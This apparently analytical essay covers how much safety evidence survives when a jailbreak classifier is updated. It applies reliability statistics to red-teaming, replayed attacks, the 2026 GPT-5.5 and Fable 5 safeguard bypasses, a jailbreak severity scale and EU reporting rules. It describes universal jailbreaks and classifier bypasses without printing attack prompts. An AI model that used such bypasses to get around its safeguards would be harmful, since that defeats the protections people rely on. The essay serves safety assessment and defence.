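Strictly, a new version starts with no clean trials. Daniels and Tudor say that testing has to begin again after any change to the software, unless there is a good reason to keep the earlier data. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that IEC 61508 is equally strict about a record of past use, which counts only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too harsh. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so.

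Littlewood and Wright showed that restarting the original test after a repair can be too lenient. If the reactor software fails on the 1,000th demand, they calculate that the repaired version must handle 5,635 demands without a failure, about 1,000 more than the original test required. A failure on the first demand raises the figure to 6,634. The next test can be shorter than the original only if the software gets through more than about 2,000 demands before failing. An early failure suggests that the software is poor in general, and a repair removes only the fault that the testers found.

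Repeating the same test after every repair also gives bad software many chances to pass. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,603 demands. If a team repaired and retested it 60 times a year, about as often as Sangfor met new threats, it would have a 45% chance of passing at least once even if none of the repairs helped. A candidate classifier that red-teamers break in their second hour should therefore face a longer test after its patch than one that holds out for 40 hours.

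Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their calculation assumes a repair never raises the failure rate, although a bad repair can make a system much less reliable.

### A new version that is probably no worse

In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider a system that engineers replace with one they think is better. An assessor knows something about the old system and has confidence c that the new one fails no more often, but makes no claim about how much worse it could be. Littlewood and colleagues then look for the belief consistent with these statements that gives the new system the highest chance of failing on its next demand.

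The simplest case shows how this works. Suppose the assessor knows that the old system fails at rate p. In the worst case, the new system also fails at rate p if it is no worse, and fails every time if it is worse. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

cp + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − p)

With a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 90% confidence, the result is about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the assessor's 10% doubt, so the old system's excellent record hardly matters before any new tests.

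New tests change this quickly, because a system that fails every time can't pass even one test. Suppose the old version has passed the reactor test, so the assessor is 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. The table gives the worst-case chance that the new version fails on its next demand. In the last three columns, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the figures for 10 and 1,000 clean tests at 90% and 99% confidence, and the others follow from their formulas. The second column is for an assessor who ignores the old version and treats every failure rate as equally likely, as Littlewood and Wright did.

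| Clean tests of the new version | Old version ignored | 50% confident it is no worse | 90% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 11% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.51% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.39% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

After ten clean tests, an assessor with 90% confidence can claim a failure chance about 16 times lower than one who starts without the old evidence. After 1,000 clean tests, the old evidence no longer helps. It is therefore most useful when a developer can repeat a test only a few times.

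None of the last three columns falls below 0.1%, however many clean tests follow, because in the worst case the new version is only as good as the old one, which is exactly at its limit. To claim more, the assessor needs grounds for believing that the old version was much better than the limit, for example that it might have had no faults at all. Someone could argue this for simple reactor software, but not for a misuse classifier.

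Littlewood and colleagues also warn against taking the old version's estimated failure rates as a starting point and updating them with the new tests, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system fails about once in 1,000 demands on average, and the new one passes 100,000 tests without a failure. This method gives a failure rate of about nine in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million. This is because, if the old version was bad, the new one may be only moderately bad, and a moderately bad version often passes tests that would expose a very bad one.

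A longer failure-free record for the old version can weaken the case for the new one. In figures that Salako and colleagues base on self-driving cars, failure-free miles with the old version helped most at around 500 million, and each mile beyond that made the claim about the new version harder to support. An old version with a better record is harder to match, so an assessor shouldn't keep the same value of c as that record grows.

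### How confident a developer can be

How much test evidence carries over now depends on c. Littlewood and colleagues know of nobody who has estimated it in practice. They suggest that programmers who try to fix a fault succeed more often than they make the software worse, so 50% is a cautious value. Salako and colleagues would estimate the doubt from how often similar fixes have reduced reliability.

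A classifier developer can use the record of past updates to estimate how likely the next one is to be harmless. If 15 updates in a row left the classifier no worse, the 3/n rule limits the share of harmful updates to about 20%, so the developer can claim 80% confidence in the next one. Claiming 90% takes 30 updates without a harmful one. Claiming 99% takes 300, or about five years at Sangfor's pace, and the pipeline would change several times before then. The record is also worth little if the tests after each update were too weak to detect that the classifier had become worse.

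A developer who claims that an update is "no worse" has to say what the claim covers. The measurements of negative flips showed that a retrained classifier nearly always misses some prompts that the old version blocked, so no developer could claim that an update is no worse on every attack. A claim about the overall rate on a stated mixture of prompts is reasonable, but a developer may need separate claims for each type of jailbreak and for harmless questions.

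Design can raise c far more than record-keeping can. In an example from Salako and colleagues, engineers add an independent monitor to a safety system, and the monitor can also trigger the safety action. The enlarged system fails only on demands where the old system would also have failed, so its failure rate can hardly be higher. Some doubt remains because the addition may interfere with the original. A patch layer that can only block works the same way, so the base classifier's red-teaming results carry over almost entirely, but its results on harmless questions do not.

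### Replaying 10,000 old attacks

A developer who can't make this argument, because training has changed the whole classifier, can start by rerunning attacks that the old version blocked. Suppose the new version blocks all 10,000 of them. By the 3/n rule, it lets through at most about 0.03% of attacks of that kind, with 95% confidence. The test doesn't cover new kinds of attack, which attackers will look for once the old ones stop working.

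The number of independent attacks may also be much smaller than the number of prompts. In 2025, Anthropic tested its release candidate on about 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions. The safeguard blocked 99.7%, so about 30 got through. If all the prompts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.4%. But if the classifier failed on one topic in ten, a set of 25 questions would miss all of those topics about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵), however many versions of each question the testers made. If only the questions counted as independent, even a perfect score would give an upper limit of about 12%. The developer would learn more from 10,000 prompts if they covered 1,000 questions.

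Testers can replay recorded attacks after every update with little effort, but a replay can't replace human red-teaming. A transcript records what someone typed after seeing how the old classifier responded. The new classifier may respond differently at the second message, and the original person would then have tried something else, while a replay sends the same messages regardless. The replay shows whether one attack is still blocked, but it doesn't measure how long a person would need to find any attack that works, as the original red-teaming did.

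Repeating the red-teaming hours for every update is hardly possible either. In Anthropic's first large exercise, invited red-teamers spent over 3,000 estimated hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got most of the questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Repeating it for 60 updates a year would take 180,000 hours, the work of about 100 full-time people. The 3,000 hours also don't prove that nobody could succeed in 1,000, although the 3/n rule might suggest it. The exercise had 405 invited participants, who averaged between seven and eight hours each, while the four people who beat the later public challenge needed at least 33. Daniels and Tudor make the same objection to software tests in which a million copies run for an hour each, because such a test doesn't show that one copy would run for two hours.

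The method of Littlewood and colleagues is most useful here, because fresh human tests are few and expensive. Suppose that 300 red-teamers each failed to break the old classifier in 40 hours, so the developer is 95% confident that at most 1% of such people would succeed. The developer retrains the classifier and is 90% confident that the new version is no worse. Ten new people then try to break it for 40 hours each, and none succeeds. The method then gives a worst-case chance of about 1.6% that the next person would succeed.

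Without the old evidence, the ten clean attempts would support a figure no better than 8.3%, and the developer would need about 62 people to reach 1.6%. The old results therefore save about 52 people's work, or 2,080 hours, per update. If the developer is only 50% confident that the new version is no worse, the worst case is 4.0%. Showing that without the old evidence would take 23 people, so the saving falls to 13 people's work. These figures assume that the new red-teamers are as skilled as the first 300 and that methods haven't improved since.

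### Anthropic's comparison of two versions

Anthropic faced this problem before its first deployment. Its largest red-teaming exercises had tested earlier classifiers, and it wrote that there was "no guarantee" that the deployed system was as robust. It had reason to suspect that the system was less robust, because the deployed classifiers were smaller and the company was aiming for fewer false positives, which usually means letting more attacks through.

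The subjects also differed. Participants in the public challenge had tried to get answers about chemical weapons, while the first deployed classifiers guarded against biological ones. This matters because the AI Security Institute's tests showed that safeguards on some subjects take far longer to break than safeguards on others.

Anthropic replayed stored attacks to connect the old results with the new system. The older system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%, so the share that got through fell by about three-quarters. Outside testers in the bounty programme had written the attacks against an early version, and the company kept those that had drawn an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

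This is an informal version of the argument from a thought-to-be-better replacement. The older system has a long record and the new one does at least as well on a shared test, so part of the record carries over. The shared test strengthens the argument because both systems faced the same prompts and the result was the opposite of what the company had feared.

The published report doesn't give the number of attacks, which affects how strongly the gap suggests that the newer system is better. With 1,000 attacks, about 69 would have got past the older system and 17 past the newer one, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. With 100 attacks, the counts would be about seven and two, and two equally good systems would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 9% of the time.

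A larger set would not remove the other weakness, that nobody had written these attacks against the release candidate. The comparison makes it likely that the new system was no worse against known methods, but the older system's red-teaming hours had measured how hard it is to find a new one. Anthropic assumed that a classifier that does better on known attacks also takes at least as long to break in a new way. That is plausible, but a fixed set of known attacks can't confirm it.

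Fresh red-teaming is the only direct check on a new version. Anthropic did some before launch and found remedies for the few jailbreaks it discovered. But applying a remedy changes the safeguard again, so the pre-launch test results then also come from an earlier version.

### Sorting the evidence after retraining

The table sorts the main kinds of evidence by what a developer can do with them after retraining a classifier.

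| Evidence about the old version | Use for the new version | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts, specialist questions and grading rules | Keep | The scores belong to the old version, but the collection can test any version |
| Records of repair times, approvals and past regressions | Keep | They describe the staff and the process, and supply the estimate of c |
| Tests of unchanged layers, such as account bans | Keep | The layers must still receive the same kind of input |
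| Red-team results for a base classifier under a new patch layer | Keep with a short argument | The developer shows that the layer can only block |
| Red-team results for the classifier before retraining | Keep with a longer argument | The developer needs a shared test, an estimate of c and some fresh red-teaming |
| Red-team results on another subject | Keep with an argument | The developer needs evidence that the subjects are equally hard to attack |
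| Block rates on old attacks and harmless questions | Redo | Any verdict may have changed, and the tests take only hours |
| Threshold setting | Redo | Retraining shifts the scores |
| Red-team results after a new policy, design or underlying model | Redo | The developer has little basis for any value of c |

The condition on unchanged layers is easy to overlook. Littlewood and colleagues note that their mathematics also covers an unchanged system that moves to a new environment, and mention the inertial platform of the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. The first Ariane 5 was lost soon after launch in 1996. When a developer retrains the first stage of a cascade, the unchanged second stage similarly faces a new environment.

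Some test evidence stops applying even if nobody retrains the model or classifier. Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. One group of eight had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model and an expert-developed jailbreak. The third group had an extra day, but its plans were no better than the internet group's, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. This suggests that the jailbreak badly weakens the model's help. Anthropic cautions against assuming the same of other jailbreaks, so a developer who relies on the trial has to repeat it when someone finds a different kind of jailbreak.

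## Outside re-testing after a patch: GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Fresh red-teaming of a patched classifier is more informative to the public when the red-teamers don't work for the developer, because they have no release date to meet. They also need access to the version that customers will use. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each changed its safeguards after outsiders bypassed them, and both published enough to show how far outsiders could check the fixes.

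### GPT-5.5 and an unverified final version

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with tighter safeguards against cyber misuse than its earlier models had. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that passes conversations about computer security to a second model, which blocks the high-risk types of answer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended the blocking to some work that defenders also do, such as using AI agents to search for software flaws on a large scale. Security professionals who prove their identity can apply to get these abilities back.

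The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for these safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including requests in long, multi-step tasks.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the Institute had a configuration problem, so the Institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same events and took them as more proof that jailbreaks remain a serious weakness even in the most capable models.

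OpenAI did have other evidence about the final version. It had run separate campaigns in which outside experts tried to get past the cyber safeguards, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak those campaigns had found and verified. Replaying known attacks doesn't show whether new ones would work, however. OpenAI also doesn't state whether the replayed set included the Institute's jailbreak, the most serious one it had disclosed.

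OpenAI could presumably have corrected the configuration mistake and sent the Institute another copy, but a quick re-test would have shown little. Suppose that the Institute's experts needed six hours on average to break the safeguards, that search times vary as randomly as simple models assume, and that the updates had no effect. Another six-hour attempt would still have failed about 37% of the time. The experts would have needed about 18 hours without a breach to be 95% confident that the safeguards had become harder to break. That is two or three working days, a short delay for a major release but a long one for an urgent patch.

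OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that made its product look worse. In the card, it disclosed how long the safeguards had lasted, that it had changed them, and that the outside check of the changes had failed, but not what the updates altered, what the configuration problem was, or whether the jailbreak still worked on the day of release. The Institute later tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and got past the safeguards every time.

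### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Only the safeguards on Fable 5 kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

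*Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic said when it announced the model that the AI Security Institute had already tested the safeguards for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The company conceded at the time that probably nobody could prevent such jailbreaks completely.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its own researchers had got past the safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. On 12 June the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat.

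That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever the person lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

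The withdrawal was like stopping production at a plant during a repair. Nobody could use the reported bypass while the two sides argued about it, so the exposure time during the analysis was zero. But nobody could use the model for anything else either. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks because of one report, and an organisation that had built its defences around Mythos 5 lost that model too, although the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards.

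Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners were over 100 companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

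### Whether the bypass was minor

Anthropic did not deny that Amazon's researchers had got past a classifier, but argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they had gained nothing of value by doing so. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

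Anthropic trains its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. It made this band wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A person who gets past the classifier may get answers only to requests in this band, which are some distance from anything dangerous. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind.

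In a later post, Anthropic listed what the cyber classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Block a large fraction, as a margin |
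| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Whether a flaw belongs in the second row or the third depends on what other companies' models can do. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests move from one row to the other, and the classifier's requirements change although nobody has edited them. The specification for the tank's shutdown doesn't change this way, because the safe pressure in a tank doesn't depend on what other tanks can hold. A safety engineer would want somebody to review this boundary at fixed intervals, and would ask how a classifier can determine during a conversation whether some other model could have found the flaw.

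The government worried about who might use the model. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes from a copy of Lutnick's letter, which named military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An official told Axios that no other company's model was a threat, because none reached the level of Mythos. On that view, it does not matter that weaker models succeeded with the same flaws. If someone can get past the classifier for a small task, officials may reasonably ask whether the same person could get past it for a large one. Amazon's researchers tried only a sample of the possible tasks. Anthropic answered that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos. It published the comparison with other models, and the officials who spoke to reporters offered no technical evidence against it.

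Officials also criticized Anthropic's conduct. One source accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and thought the ban would never have happened if it had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The two sides also disagree on whether the government had cleared the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Other officials, quoted in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, accused the company of releasing the model before a new government clearinghouse was ready to review it.

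Independent specialists mostly sided with Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line". More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could also find flaws, and that the ban was taking tools from defenders while Chinese models were only months behind.

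Uren criticized both sides. He thought a formal assessment of new models and their safeguards would be a better basis for such decisions than phone calls from Amazon's chief executive, but he also thought Anthropic had brushed off a concern it could easily have agreed to look into. Brown (2026), in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, suspected retaliation against Anthropic for refusing earlier to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Export control experts told Reuters that the department might lack the authority, since people use an AI model remotely and nobody ships it abroad.

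Brown also quotes Anthropic's warning that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". This seems right, given that the AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in nearly every system it has reported on. That doesn't mean a developer may ignore a narrow jailbreak, and Anthropic did eventually patch this one.

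### The new classifier and who tested it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts. With a single miss, testers would have needed about 475 attempts to be 95% confident that the block rate was above 99%.

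The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, though it is the effect most users would notice. Anthropic said the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, so the patch made the product worse for programmers in order to block something the company considered harmless. A developer that needs a regulator's permission to sell its product again has a strong incentive to over-tighten, and doing so will help it pass a test that checks only whether the reported technique still works.

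Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. This arrangement is better than the one for GPT-5.5, because testers who have both versions can measure what the patch changed. But the public knows the result only through Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both sets of safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic doesn't say how many hours or attempts the testing involved, or whether the researchers found another way past the safeguards.

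If CAISI thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, its testing supports Anthropic's claim that the bypass was minor, but also makes it harder to explain why the whole public had to go without the model for nearly three weeks. If CAISI also had reservations, Anthropic's one-sentence summary leaves them out. CAISI could settle this by publishing its own account.

Lutnick described the process differently in a statement quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), writing that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) adds that his letter of 30 June referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". Neither phrase shows how much the decision depended on the new classifier and how much on Anthropic's promises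 about future cooperation.

Anthropic promised to give government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell officials about significant jailbreaks, and to share the safeguards it builds in response "so they can be independently tested". If it keeps these promises, a second team will routinely check the more important patches. The promises are voluntary, and Anthropic itself asked for strong regulation that would apply the same rules to every frontier developer.

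### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way of saying how bad a jailbreak was. After the model's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cyber jailbreaks, on which it was working with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

| Criterion | Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
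|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further | Output at the level of an expert, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | A single prompt, or nearly |
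| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | A trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public |

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or public it is. The assessor may not lower the result but may raise it, for instance if the weakness will take a long time to patch or the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others.

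Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it at that time would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would get level 0, even though the model would do the same thing, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell.

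If Anthropic's account is accurate, the June bypass would probably have been level 0 too. The scale wouldn't have ended the dispute, because the government thought a model this powerful was qualitatively different. But to argue for a higher level, officials would have had to identify something the bypass made possible that other models couldn't do, and testers can check that in a few days.

The scale gives more detail on how serious a jailbreak is than on how fast to respond. Anthropic attached an action only to the most severe class, and no level has a deadline. For that class, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The US cybersecurity agency did set deadlines for ordinary software on 10 June, when it told federal agencies to patch flaws on shorter,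 risk-based schedules. The newsletter Uren writes for reports that the order prioritizes flaws that attackers are already using, that they can easily automate, and that give them broad access to a system.

A developer could derive deadlines from the exponential levels. If the harm from an open jailbreak grows with its severity and with the time it stays open, each step up in severity should shorten the permitted time by the same factor. To use invented numbers, if each level is four times as serious as the last and the developer allows eight days for level 2, level 3 would get two days and level 4 would get twelve hours. Twelve hours is enough for automated tests and perhaps the first stage of a staged release. Eight days also leaves time for outsiders to attack the new version. Publishing a table of such deadlines would let outsiders check whether the developer had met them.

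The developer does the scoring, and the rule against lowering a level doesn't help if the original scores were too low. Somebody also has to run the same tasks on other models to confirm the severity, and a deadline that starts at confirmation leaves out that time. The discoverability score assumes that a jailbreak known to one trusted reporter is known to nobody else, which the developer can't verify. A careful assessor would give such a jailbreak at least a low score, and a higher one if the reporter had found it quickly.

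### Loosening the biology classifier

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its own assessments suggested that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The block allowed the company to release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. As a result, people who asked Fable 5 about their symptoms or a laboratory result often got an answer from a weaker model.

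Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), dated 7 August, announced an update that cut these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. The classifier still blocks questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional researchers can't yet rely on the model. Anthropic plans a vetted access route for them. If the new version still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, then harmless requests triggered at least about 85% of the old fallbacks.

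Over several weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out the permitted uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules, generated new training data from those rules, and retrained the classifier. These steps changed much more than a threshold. In the terms of IEC 61508, the team went back to the requirements and worked forward from there.

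The last step was a check that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions. Anthropic published nothing else about false negatives, neither a block rate nor a count of harmful requests that the old version stopped and the new one allows. It mentions outsiders who commented on the rules, but none who attacked the retrained classifier. It also doesn't mention a bug bounty of the kind it generally runs before such changes. Such tests may have taken place without being mentioned.

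The two changes to Fable 5 got very different amounts of visible checking. In June, after a bypass that Anthropic considered trivial, government researchers tested both the old version of a classifier and its stricter replacement. In August, the company loosened a classifier on the subject where it says misuse could be catastrophic, and published only its own assurance. A plan that reserved the heaviest review for loosening would have checked the August change more thoroughly. The cooperation promised on 30 June doesn't clearly close this gap, because it covers safeguards released with new models or built in response to jailbreaks, and the August update was a response to complaints about blocking.

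Anthropic still had reason to loosen the classifier, since refusing nearly everything about biology harms patients and students, and it waited two months and consulted specialists before narrowing it. But it did not say who had attacked the new version, for how many hours and with what result. One sentence on this would have given the public roughly the information that OpenAI's card gave about GPT-5.5 in April.

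### When the EU expects an updated safety report

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for more than a sentence of disclosure, but most of it is private. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer of one of the most powerful models sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's most serious risks acceptable and listing foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

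The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The code's examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a material change in the model's capabilities or in how people use it, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original evaluations were inaccurate. If the update is needed because the developer deliberately changed the model, it must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it must finish within a reasonable time. For its most capable models, the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

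The list of examples doesn't include a new version of a classifier. On a natural reading, a patch that closes a jailbreak and doesn't undermine the argument for the model's safety needs no new report. The six-monthly update doesn't clearly cover such a patch either, because one of the exceptions applies when the model's own capabilities, tendencies and means of acting haven't changed since the last report. A developer that patched every six days could replace its classifier about 30 times in half a year without having to tell the AI Office.

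The discovery of a jailbreak is more likely to trigger an update to the developer's report than the patch that follows. OpenAI's case for GPT-5.5 presumably depended on the cyber safeguards, so a universal jailbreak found after release would probably undermine it. The Institute found its universal jailbreak in time for the launch documents, so the report should have covered both the jailbreak and the failed verification from the start. The June bypass of Fable 5 is harder to classify. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the explanation in its report still held, and the developer is the first to make that judgement.

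The August loosening comes closest to requiring a new report. If Anthropic's explanation relied on blocking almost all biology questions, the company deliberately removed that support, and the code's logic would call for a fresh assessment before release. If the explanation relied on blocking harmful and dual-use questions, Anthropic could argue that nothing material had changed. Only the company and the AI Office know which explanation the report contains. The code asks developers to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and lets them leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards.
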